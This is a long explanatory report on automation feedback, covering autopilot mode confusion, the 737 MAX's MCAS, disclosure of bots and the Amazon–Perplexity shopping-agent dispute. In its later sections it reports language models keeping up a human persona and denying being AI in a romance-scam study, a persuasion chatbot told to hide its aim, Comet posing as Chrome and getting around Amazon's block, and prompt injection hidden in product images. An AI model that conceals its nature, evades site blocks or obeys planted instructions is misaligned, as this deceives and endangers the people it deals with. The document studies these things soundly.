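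Norman uses the Cape Cod crash to show that a lack of feedback can be fatal even without automation. The crash does show this, but it also shows that his talkative first officer is an ideal, not a typical colleague. His summary of flight 006 is too kind to the crew. He writes that they had no time to find the cause once the autopilot reached its limit, but they had known about the engine problem well before then.

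His broader point still holds, because the control wheel was in plain view on both flights, so neither crew strictly lacked information. But a visible signal does little to alert people who have no reason to look at it. When Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the second officer failed to notice the wheel despite having read the report of the original incident.

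### Not knowing which mode the autopilot is in

On flight 006, the crew at least knew what the autopilot was set to do. Later autopilots had many modes, which made even that uncertain. A mode is a setting that determines how a machine behaves and responds to instructions. Mode confusion occurs when the operator is wrong about which mode the machine is in.

On one airliner, pilots used the same display to set either a rate or an angle of descent. The numbers for 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost alike, so a pilot had to check a separate label to know which one the autopilot would follow. Some autopilots also changed mode by themselves, for example when the aircraft reached a chosen height or flew too slowly.

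Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how well pilots kept track of such modes on the Boeing 737-300. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About 67% of respondents agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they didn't understand. Pilots who had been surprised were probably more likely to reply, so the true percentages may be lower. The respondents' descriptions of particular incidents are more useful, and in 28 of these incidents the automation had changed mode without a command from the pilot.

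Sarter and Woods then asked 20 pilots to fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen were experienced with the aircraft, and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers gave them situations that would reveal what they knew about the automation.

Before take-off, each pilot explained how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. At that speed, the automatic throttle is still increasing the engines' power, so a pilot who only pulls the levers back will find them moving forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out disconnecting the automatic throttle. One of the four who included it did so because he believed it was standard procedure, and didn't know the reason for it.

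Later in the flight, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The symbols that depended on the signal disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at it. Sarter and Woods conclude that removing a symbol may be a poor way to warn people of a fault. A busy person is more likely to notice something new than something missing.

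The simulator could not be flown by hand close to the ground, and the pilots answered questions during the simulation, so the failure rates don't predict how often crews make these mistakes in service. But mode confusion has contributed to real accidents. Sarter and Woods describe a crash at Bangalore, India, in which a pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. The selection would have been harmless at any other time, but within that range it also switched the autopilot to a mode that reduced the engines to idle. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

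*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) identifies three conditions that together make such surprises most likely: the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the crew does not fully understand how it works, and the automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, not from the displays. By then the aircraft might already have flown through the altitude where it was supposed to level off.

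Better training could fill in the gaps in pilots' understanding, but airlines are under pressure to keep it short, which saves them money. Woods and Sarter report a comment from training managers that pilots learn some basic modes in class and "the rest of the system on the line", meaning on passenger flights, where the gaps put crew and passengers at risk.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. The engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was already steep. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. To counter the engines' effect, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

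According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the original version of MCAS pushed the nose down when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the measured angle was still above the threshold five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

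Indonesian investigators found that MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors (Los Angeles Times, 2019). On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew countered it each time until the last few. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a similar fault on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 led to the deaths of all 157 people on board.

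Whenever MCAS moved the stabiliser, the pilots could see large trim wheels turning beside their knees. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement from these wheels, the change in the flight path or the extra force on the control column. It also assumed that they would then follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim and adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

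But the trim wheels also turn in ordinary flight, when other automatic systems adjust the stabiliser. A pilot who sees them turning knows that something is moving the stabiliser, but not that a faulty sensor is the cause. People can therefore perceive an action without knowing why it is happening or whether it is a fault.

Boeing had not described MCAS in the Lion Air pilots' manual, and according to the Los Angeles Times, Indonesian investigators found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly when it malfunctioned. The crew also had no working alert for a disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors. Indonesia's recommendations included activating that alert, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

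The same aircraft had malfunctioned on its previous flight, with different pilots. They noticed that it was trimming itself nose-down, switched off the electric trim and reached their destination. The captain then told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a pressure-difference warning light. He didn't mention the faulty sensor or MCAS, because nothing in the cockpit had indicated either. When an alert omits the cause of a fault, the cause may also be missing from the records that people consult afterwards.

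After the Lion Air crash, a Boeing bulletin and an emergency directive from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pointed pilots to the runaway-stabiliser procedure. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's safety committee, reproduces both documents. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but that was not enough because the aircraft was still trimmed so far nose-down that they had to keep pulling hard on the column. Shortly before the crash, the electric trim was working again, and MCAS made one more nose-down movement.

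### Too many warnings at once

These accidents can also support the opposite conclusion, that the pilots had too many signals. The faulty sensor set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the captain's control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB's chairman, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, said pilots faced "multiple alarms and alerts at the same time". An MCAS alert might only have added to the confusion.

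Boeing had not tested this combination. Its simulator tests reproduced only the stabiliser movement, without the faulty sensor that would have caused the other warnings. Based on these tests, Boeing classified an unwanted activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". On the Lion Air and Ethiopian flights, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

The general problem, which Woods and Sarter call the escalation principle, is hard to avoid. As a situation gets worse, people must deal with more information, so a clumsy display takes the most attention when they have the least to spare. The MAX pilots' problem differed from alert fatigue because they had several urgent warnings about a real fault.

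The content of the warnings matters more than their number. One bad sensor produced several alerts about its effects and none that identified the cause. A single message that the left angle-of-attack sensor was unreliable, and that the automatic trim was acting on its readings, would have been more useful than the airspeed and altitude alerts together. To reduce the load on the crew, the designer would also have to group or suppress the alerts about effects.

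US regulations already required alerts to be understandable when several occur at once. However, according to the NTSB, the FAA's guidance gave no clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts when predicting pilots' responses. The NTSB made seven recommendations. It wanted better ways to test such predictions, and diagnostic tools to help pilots see which failure to deal with first.

Boeing fixed MCAS mostly by limiting what it could do. According to Boeing, the new version activates only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and always lets the pilot override it with the control column. Boeing also said it was updating its manuals and training. With these limits, less depends on the crew understanding the system in time. For a function that must act quickly, that may be safer than relying on an alert, even a perfectly worded one.

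### Feedback that grows with the effort

Norman was as critical of alarms as of silence. An alarm with a single threshold gives no sign of trouble until the threshold is reached, and then it interrupts everything. He wanted continual feedback, more like the ordinary conversation of a good crew. One way to do this is to grade the feedback by how hard the automation is working, with a quiet indication when it is doing a little more than usual and an urgent one when it is near its limit.

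Flight 006 shows how much time this might gain. We can measure the autopilot's effort as the angle of the control wheel divided by its limit of 22.9 degrees. Suppose a small light came on at 30% and a spoken message followed at 80%. These thresholds are invented and chosen with hindsight.

| Signal | Effort | Time before the captain disconnected the autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Small light | 30% | At least 140 seconds |
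| Spoken message | 80% | At least 100 seconds |
| Simple alarm at the limit | 100% | 67 seconds |

Even a simple alarm would have sounded while the wings were still almost level, giving the captain more than a minute's warning. The graded signals would have added at least 33 to 73 seconds. He was already preoccupied, so nobody can say whether he would have responded, but the signal would have been about the very thing he was missing.

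The light would also come on during some harmless flights. In turbulence, an autopilot may turn the wheel a long way for a second or two, so the designer would have to measure effort over a longer period, which would delay the signal. If the first threshold were set too low, pilots would learn to ignore the light.

Besides a gauge of MCAS's effort, the 737 MAX pilots also needed to know which sensor reading it was using and that the other sensor disagreed. MCAS was acting to prevent a stall that wasn't happening, so a gauge of its effort alone might have convinced them that they really were about to stall. Feedback graded only by effort works when the automation is responding to the real situation but running out of power to deal with it. If the automation has misread the situation, its supervisor needs to see the evidence it is acting on.

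In 1989, Norman thought that any competent programmer could make an autopilot report one particular kind of growing correction, but that nobody knew how to cover faults the designer hadn't foreseen. Language models can now describe an unfamiliar trend in plain words, so the harder questions are probably whether the description is correct and when it is worth interrupting someone. Barshi cites research from 1989 to 2024 and argues that aviation still struggles with the supervisory role.

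### Supervisors who are not pilots

Airline pilots have extensive training, regular tests, checklists and at least one colleague beside them. People who supervise a partly automated car or a software agent usually have none of these. If trained pilots lose track of what their automation is doing, untrained people are unlikely to do better.

In the studies by Sarter and Woods, experienced pilots had less trouble with the automation. In the survey, 72% of pilots who were new to this kind of cockpit agreed that the automation still surprised them, compared with 42% of those who had flown a similar one before. In the simulator, five of the six pilots still in training at least once entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode that would follow it. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots did so.

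Sarter and Woods suggest that these pilots treated the automation like a colleague who would understand what to do from the new target alone. Software agents that take instructions in ordinary language encourage the same assumption, and their users have even less reason to doubt it.

Drivers can have much less time to respond than pilots. The crew of flight 006 had more than three minutes, whereas a car at 110 km/h covers about 30 metres every second. Graded feedback could help a driver if heavy rain gradually makes the lane markings harder for the software to detect, but not if a lorry suddenly pulls out. In a later essay, Norman warns that people who supervise a mostly automated car will grow complacent, because it may work properly for hundreds or even thousands of hours. Drivers who have stopped watching the road need more time to respond.

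Unlike an aircraft in flight, a software agent can usually be paused safely, so its supervisor has time to read an explanation. More often, the supervisor doesn't know there is something to read. Suppose an agent prepares an expenses claim from 40 receipts and guesses the amounts it can't make out. The finished claim looks equally tidy whether it contains two guesses or 25, much as the 747's wings stayed level while the autopilot approached the limit of its control.

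Here, the number of guesses is a simple measure of how hard the agent had to work. The agent could list two guesses at the end of the claim, but stop and ask for better copies once it reached ten. A message to someone without training should also state the consequence and the remedy. A pilot could use "80% of control limit", but an employee needs to know which receipts to check before signing the claim.

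## Bots that say they are bots

An employee who gives a software agent 40 receipts knows that a machine will prepare the expense claim, but somebody who answers the phone may not know that the caller is a machine. In 2018, Google introduced Duplex, a voice assistant that booked restaurant tables and appointments by phone and used "ums" and "ahs" to sound human. Critics called this deceitful, and Google soon said that Duplex would identify itself.

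Disclosure means telling a person they are dealing with a machine. It takes only a second or two, so its main drawback is the cooperation or business lost once people know.

### A game with mislabelled partners

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) measured this downside with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows standard payoffs, which *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used in a later experiment. The first number in each cell is player A's score, and the second is player B's.

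| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But if both players defect, they get only 1 point each. Repeating the game gives them a reason to cooperate, because each can punish a defection in later rounds. Over 50 rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 150 points each, and two who always defect earn 50.

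Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues recruited 698 people through Mechanical Turk. Each played at least 50 rounds with either another person or a bot. The bot used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers told about half the participants the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite, to separate the effect of the partner's play from the effect of what participants were told.

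Averaged over true and false labels, people cooperated with bots 46% of the time and with humans 41% of the time. Revealing that a partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. If the label had the same effect whether the partner was really a bot or a human, these averages imply roughly the following rates.

| Partner | What the participant believed | Participants | Estimated cooperation |
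|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Human | 160 | 51% |
| Human | Human | 170 | 46% |
| Bot | Bot | 188 | 41% |
| Human | Bot | 180 | 36% |

People therefore cooperated more with the bot than with a human only when they thought the bot was human. When they knew it was a bot, they cooperated with it less than with a human for much of the game. The gap closed towards the end, but only because people had started cooperating less with each other.

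In the first round, the label made no significant difference. From the second round, people cooperated less with a partner labelled a bot, even if that partner had cooperated so far, and the gap lasted until the end of the 50 rounds. The bot's algorithm, S++, may have made this worse. S++ lowers its target score when its partner defects, and a lower target makes it less likely to try to restore mutual cooperation. Its target fell further when people knew it was a bot.

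The researchers told another 190 people that their partner was a bot and advised them that people seemed to do better when they treated it like a human. These participants behaved much like those who got no advice.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues attribute the penalty to prejudice, but some of it may be reasonable. People may cooperate partly because they care what the other player earns, and a bot has no use for points. People who cooperated less with the bot also tended to earn less, so defecting wasn't harmless. But a stretch of mutual cooperation raises both a player's cooperation rate and their score, so we can't tell from the correlation how much any one person would have gained by trusting the bot more.

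### Sales calls

Disclosure had a much larger effect on sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to get a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Some bots never disclosed that they were bots. Others did so at the start of the conversation, at the end or after the purchase, according to RTInsights' *Credible Chatbots Outperform Humans*.

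Bots that didn't say they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Saying so before the conversation cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%. Bots that disclosed this early would make about 20 sales for every 25 made by inexperienced workers.

Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and had much shorter calls. They thought the bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the same technology had matched proficient staff when customers didn't know they were talking to a bot. The negative effect of disclosure was smaller among customers who had used AI before, and when disclosure came later. But customers who learn about the bot only after buying can't consider that when deciding whether to buy.

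A purchase rate also does not measure whether the product suited the buyer. The company lost sales, but the customers who refused may have missed a good offer or avoided a bad one.

The penalty looks smaller when people have more reason to take the call. For *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2025) worked with a truck-sharing platform whose voice bot phoned 11,000 drivers. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a bot reduced the probability of a response by around 11%. This isn't directly comparable with a fall in purchases, but a driver looking for work probably has more patience with a bot than a customer who never asked for a sales call.

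Xu and colleagues also added interjections and filler words to the bot's speech. These raised the probability of a response by more than 5.6%, made conversations 24.9% longer and made drivers 10.1% more likely to express an intention to accept an order. The additions still improved results when the bot disclosed that it was a bot. The platform has adopted these features, so its drivers now hear the same kind of "um" that people objected to in Duplex. If the disclosure is clear, the "um" no longer hides from drivers that they are talking to a bot, but it reduces what the platform loses by disclosing.

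Calls that ask for a commitment may be harder to improve. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared AI and human callers who tried to persuade people to repay overdue loans, and found the AI substantially less effective. Handing over to humans after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment. The experiment didn't test disclosure, but the researchers suggest that AI may be worse at obtaining promises that feel binding. If people feel less bound by a promise to a machine, a friendlier voice may not help much.

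### What changes with newer models

The 2019 experiments predate today's language models, and even the truck drivers' calls took place in 2022 or earlier. Jiang and colleagues ran the prisoner's dilemma with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2024. Each of their 30 participants played 50 rounds against each of three opponents: a supposed human, a supposed rule-based program and a declared language model. The declared identity significantly affected most measures of cooperation, so labels still mattered, at least in this small sample.

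A much larger experiment in July 2026 found no penalty for disclosing that a chatbot is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults each chat with GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. The chatbot argued for the policy using facts and evidence, and had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

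| What people saw | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the bot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label appeared on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout it, and 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. But it gave them almost no new information, since 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

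The sales-call penalty may still exist. A label can only change the behaviour of people who would otherwise have thought they were dealing with a person, and a good synthetic voice on the phone is harder to recognise than a chatbot in a survey. Where a label carries the smallest penalty, it may also have the least effect on what people believe.

For persuasion, though, people may care less about who is talking. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. One possible reason is that people can judge an argument without trusting whoever makes it, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma they have to guess what their partner will do.

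The wording of the disclosure mattered far more. The third group was told which position the chatbot would argue for, what method it would use and that it had been instructed to hide its goal. This disclosure halved the chatbot's effect. People also rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against the campaign.

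Participants may have been reacting partly to the concealment, because the experiment tested all the extra information together. A bot that conceals nothing might get a milder reaction when it states its purpose. Participants also had to complete two exchanges with the chatbot, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr couldn't measure how many would have ignored it or left at once. A company that wants to know how disclosure would affect its phone line needs that figure, from calls made with a current voice model.

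### What the law requires

California's bot law has applied since July 2019, but it covers only some kinds of deception. Under California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, it is illegal to use a bot online if all of the following are true:

- the user intends to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity
- the purpose is to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication
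- the aim is to encourage a commercial sale or purchase, or to influence a vote

Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. A bot that passes for a person but describes its product truthfully may also be legal, because the second condition isn't met. The law defines "online" in terms of websites and applications, so it appears to exclude ordinary phone calls like those in the sales experiment. Customers can't sue under the law itself, but the state's Attorney General can seek fines of up to $2,500 per violation, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2019).

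The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have gone further by requiring any bot that a reasonable person could take for a human to disclose at first contact what it was and to answer truthfully when asked. A committee held the bill back in August 2025.

In the European Union, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers AI systems intended to interact directly with people, by phone as well as online, whatever the bot is for and whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system or has it developed and offers it under its own name, must design it so that people are informed, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. That deadline rules out the late disclosure that protected sales in the 2019 experiment. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual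 turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

The AI Omnibus, an amending law, gave providers whose generative systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the content those systems produce. It did not change the August deadline for bots that talk to people. The European Commission (2026) approved the text of its guidance on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duty took effect.

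Article 50(1) has an exception for interactions that are obviously artificial to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, given the context. The European Commission interprets this as covering only cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough. A code assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, and so does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game if every likely player would recognise it as AI. A help-desk chatbot for the public doesn't, because some users may think a person is replying.

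By that standard, a chatbot like the one in the British experiment would probably need a label, even though at least 98% of participants recognised it without one. The rule still has some use, because if 1% to 2% of the public were mistaken, then in 10,000 to 20,000 of every million conversations the person wouldn't know they were talking to a machine. With everyone else, the label would disadvantage the operator very little.

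Under the guidance, calling the bot an "assistant" is too vague, and a distinctive tone on the phone isn't enough by itself. One prominent notice will usually do, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, complaints handling and AI companions. The duty still applies when an employee could step in. No notice is necessary, however, if an employee properly reviews an AI draft and sends it as the main person in the conversation.

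Police may use undercover bots where the law authorises them, but a bot that takes crime reports from the public must disclose that it is a bot. This duty protects only people, so it doesn't cover an agent's exchanges with a website when no person is meant to see them.

A bot must also say it is a bot when someone asks. Developers can't rely on the underlying language model to do this. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then tested each model 20 times on each of five challenges, such as "Are you a bot?" None of the models ever disclosed that it was an AI. These models are no longer current, but the result shows how easily an operator's instructions could override an honest default.

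Telling people what the bot was trying to do worked best in the British experiment, but none of these laws requires it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to the EU's rules on political advertising as a possible model. Those rules require advertisements to name their sponsor and, if they are targeted using personal data, to give the main reasons a person is seeing them. Extending this to chatbots would require some form of audit, because a dishonest campaign could misstate its purpose.

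### Whether people should be free to refuse a bot

People in a conversation decide whether to continue, how much to reveal and how far to trust what they hear. An argument for disclosure, despite its drawbacks, is that someone who wrongly thinks they are talking to a person makes these choices on a false basis, and the company that arranged this has in effect made part of the decision for them.

Commenting to Nature Middle East on the 2019 game, the data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt hoped people would have a right to know whether they are dealing with a bot in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He also warned that developers pursuing efficiency can easily overlook the benefits of human contact, which are hard to measure.

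Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues accept that the people affected must make the choice. They point out that a bot can't ask for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. People could only agree in advance to a general policy that lets bots deceive them in certain circumstances. Some might agree if they valued the better results enough.

The argument against disclosure is that people refuse bots out of prejudice and are worse off as a result. They passed up points in the game, and on the phone they dismissed a bot that could do the job as well as a proficient worker. A help desk may be the clearest example, since a customer might wait for a human when the bot could have solved the problem straight away.

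Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare hiding that a bot is a bot with blind auditions, in which musicians play behind a screen so that the jury can't discriminate against women. Orchestras get better players as a result. But the comparison is weak in two respects. The jury knows about the screen and can object to it, while a caller who believes the bot is human can't object to the concealment. The screen also protects musicians from unfair treatment, but the researchers see no need to be fair to machines, so efficiency is the only reason left for hiding the bot.

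Sales lost to disclosure also differ from sales lost to a faulty phone line. If the line cuts off 80 of 100 sales, it stops customers who wanted to buy, whereas customers who learn they are talking to a bot can still buy and choose not to. Counting 80 sales lost to disclosure entirely as a loss assumes that the right measure of what customers wanted is what they would have chosen while believing the bot was a person.

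Those 80 customers may have refused for different reasons. Some may dislike buying financial products from a machine, just as others dislike buying them on the doorstep, and they lose nothing they care about by refusing. Others may not have needed the product and found it easier to say no to a bot. A third group may have wanted it but wrongly assumed the bot was incompetent. Only this third reason clearly supports the argument from prejudice, and the experiment doesn't show how many customers had it.

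That group's refusal is only partly informed, because they know the caller is a bot but not how good it is. Giving them more information is a better remedy than concealment, though it may be hard to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither a sentence of advice nor 50 rounds of play had any effect. Previous experience with AI did reduce the penalty in the sales calls, so the loss may shrink as more people get used to competent bots.

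The reply is weaker when the refusal harms somebody else. Suppose a clinic's bot phones to confirm appointments, and a patient hangs up on hearing that it is a bot. If the patient then misses the appointment, another patient has waited longer than necessary. The clinic could offer to transfer the call to staff, which would cost money but save some appointments without deceiving anyone. It would also make the patient's choice more meaningful, since otherwise refusing the bot means going without the call.

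Disclosure may even improve the result of some conversations. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people could find it easier to give a bot negative feedback about a product because they needn't worry about embarrassing anyone. If so, a company calling customers for feedback would hear fewer complaints if it passed its bot off as a person.

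## Shopping agents and the websites they visit

The EU's disclosure duty doesn't cover a website's servers. On a shopping site, an agent may log in to a customer's account, compare products and pay for one while the site's owner assumes the customer is clicking. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over this in November 2025. It wanted Perplexity's shopping agent to identify itself, and Perplexity replied that Amazon only wanted this so it could block the agent.

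### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity's agent, the Assistant, is part of its web browser, Comet. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out how a purchase works:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find something, such as a kettle.
2. Comet, which runs on the user's own computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
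4. The servers return an instruction, such as which link to click.
5. Comet follows the instruction and requests the next page.

According to a brief supporting Perplexity, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly. Amazon receives each request from the user's computer, so the request looks much like one the user made by hand.

### Each side's case

The dispute began before Comet. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter to Perplexity on Amazon's behalf, says that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through Amazon accounts it managed. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's agent in the store, presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity refused to identify the agent, so Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version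 that got past the block.

Amazon's conditions of use require agents to identify themselves. Kaba argues that this lets Amazon monitor agents that put customers' data at risk. Researchers had shown that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or picture that the AI reads. Kaba adds that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery method. He also notes that Amazon had spent money tracing and blocking it, then had to do so again.

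Perplexity answered that it had no legal duty to identify Comet in any particular way, and that browsers such as Microsoft Edge and Opera also present themselves much as Chrome does, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. Perplexity said Amazon wanted to recognise the agent so that it could block it and make customers look at advertisements. Amazon had complained that its advertisers don't pay to show ads to "automated agents". The motive is plausible, since advertising brings Amazon $68.6 billion, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*.

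Amazon's complaint about how well Comet shops is weak. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that people install Comet and send it to Amazon deliberately, and that an agent can skip the sponsored products that clutter Amazon's search results. Customers can judge for themselves whether the agent chooses badly.

The security argument is better. A dishonest seller could hide an instruction for agents in a product photo on Amazon's own site, and Amazon is well placed to find and remove the listing. Knowing which buyers had used an agent would make that easier. But Educated Guesswork doubts that this explains the lawsuit, since criminals already have easier ways to defraud Amazon's customers.

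### The injunction and the appeal

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided, against Perplexity over its shopping agent. She found that an agent's continued access to a website may be unlawful once the website has prohibited it, even if the user has given permission, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim* (Rijo, 2026) reports that she also called the question a close call. A stay suspended the ban on 30 March while Perplexity appealed, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*.

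The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the injunction on 4 August. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal act penalises whoever intentionally "accesses" a protected computer without authorisation. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning:

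- To access a computer means to enter it, or a part of it such as a file.
- The act is about access by a person, and the Assistant is a tool.
- Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, which doesn't amount to entering Amazon's servers.
- The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

Courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the accused, and the judges did so here. They worried that Amazon's reading would expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and thought the ban would "impair consumer choice". On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

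At the hearing, Amazon's lawyer had argued that the user can't be acting alone, because the shopping stops if the connection to Perplexity's servers is cut. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could put a smaller AI model on the user's computer, which would work without the connection, and that Amazon would be about as unhappy with that. But the article also notes that a company could send its own commands through a user's browser without any request from the user. Where a request comes from is therefore a poor guide to who is responsible for it. An agent that did the same shopping from a browser in its developer's data centre might fare worse under this ruling, although Amazon would notice little difference.

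### What the ruling left open

The judges settled the appeal on the meaning of "access" and did not decide whether a shopping agent has to identify itself, although Perplexity's choice not to identify its agent was at the centre of the dispute. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Perplexity could still be liable under other laws.

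One of those is a separate fraud provision of the same act. According to HaystackID, the court did not rule on it because Amazon hadn't pressed it on appeal. In its original complaint, Amazon alleged that Perplexity committed fraud partly by hiding the agent's activity. A court that ruled on this claim would have to consider the concealment directly.

The judges noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms bind Amazon's customers, but Perplexity decides how Comet identifies itself. If Amazon closed the accounts of people who used hidden agents, it would punish customers for a choice they hadn't made and may not know about. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, warns that people could face legal trouble unless they check for permission before visiting each site. He also asks why the law shouldn't support Amazon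 when the company has stated its wishes so clearly.

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with its own servers. The alleged inconsistency could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet's requests reach Amazon, because the ruling depended on that.

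### The blocking of Muse

The day before, Amazon had blocked another shopping agent, Meta's Muse. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove its site from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was breaching Amazon's conditions of use.

Amazon said that Meta had never told it Muse would visit the store, that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon's spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison suits a service that sells other companies' goods under its own brand, but it fits less well when a customer wants help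 using their own Amazon account.

*Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains why Amazon turned to its conditions of use. The Ninth Circuit had ruled out the hacking law, and Meta's Muse had no name that Amazon could list in its robots.txt file, where websites state which automated visitors they don't want.

### Names that anyone can copy

A browser or agent usually identifies itself with a user-agent string, a line of text it sends with every page request. Chrome's string includes the names "Mozilla", "AppleWebKit" and "Safari" as well as "Chrome". Many websites look for particular names and switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, so developers of new browsers copy the names of established ones. Educated Guesswork notes that the Vivaldi browser mostly sends Chrome's string unchanged.

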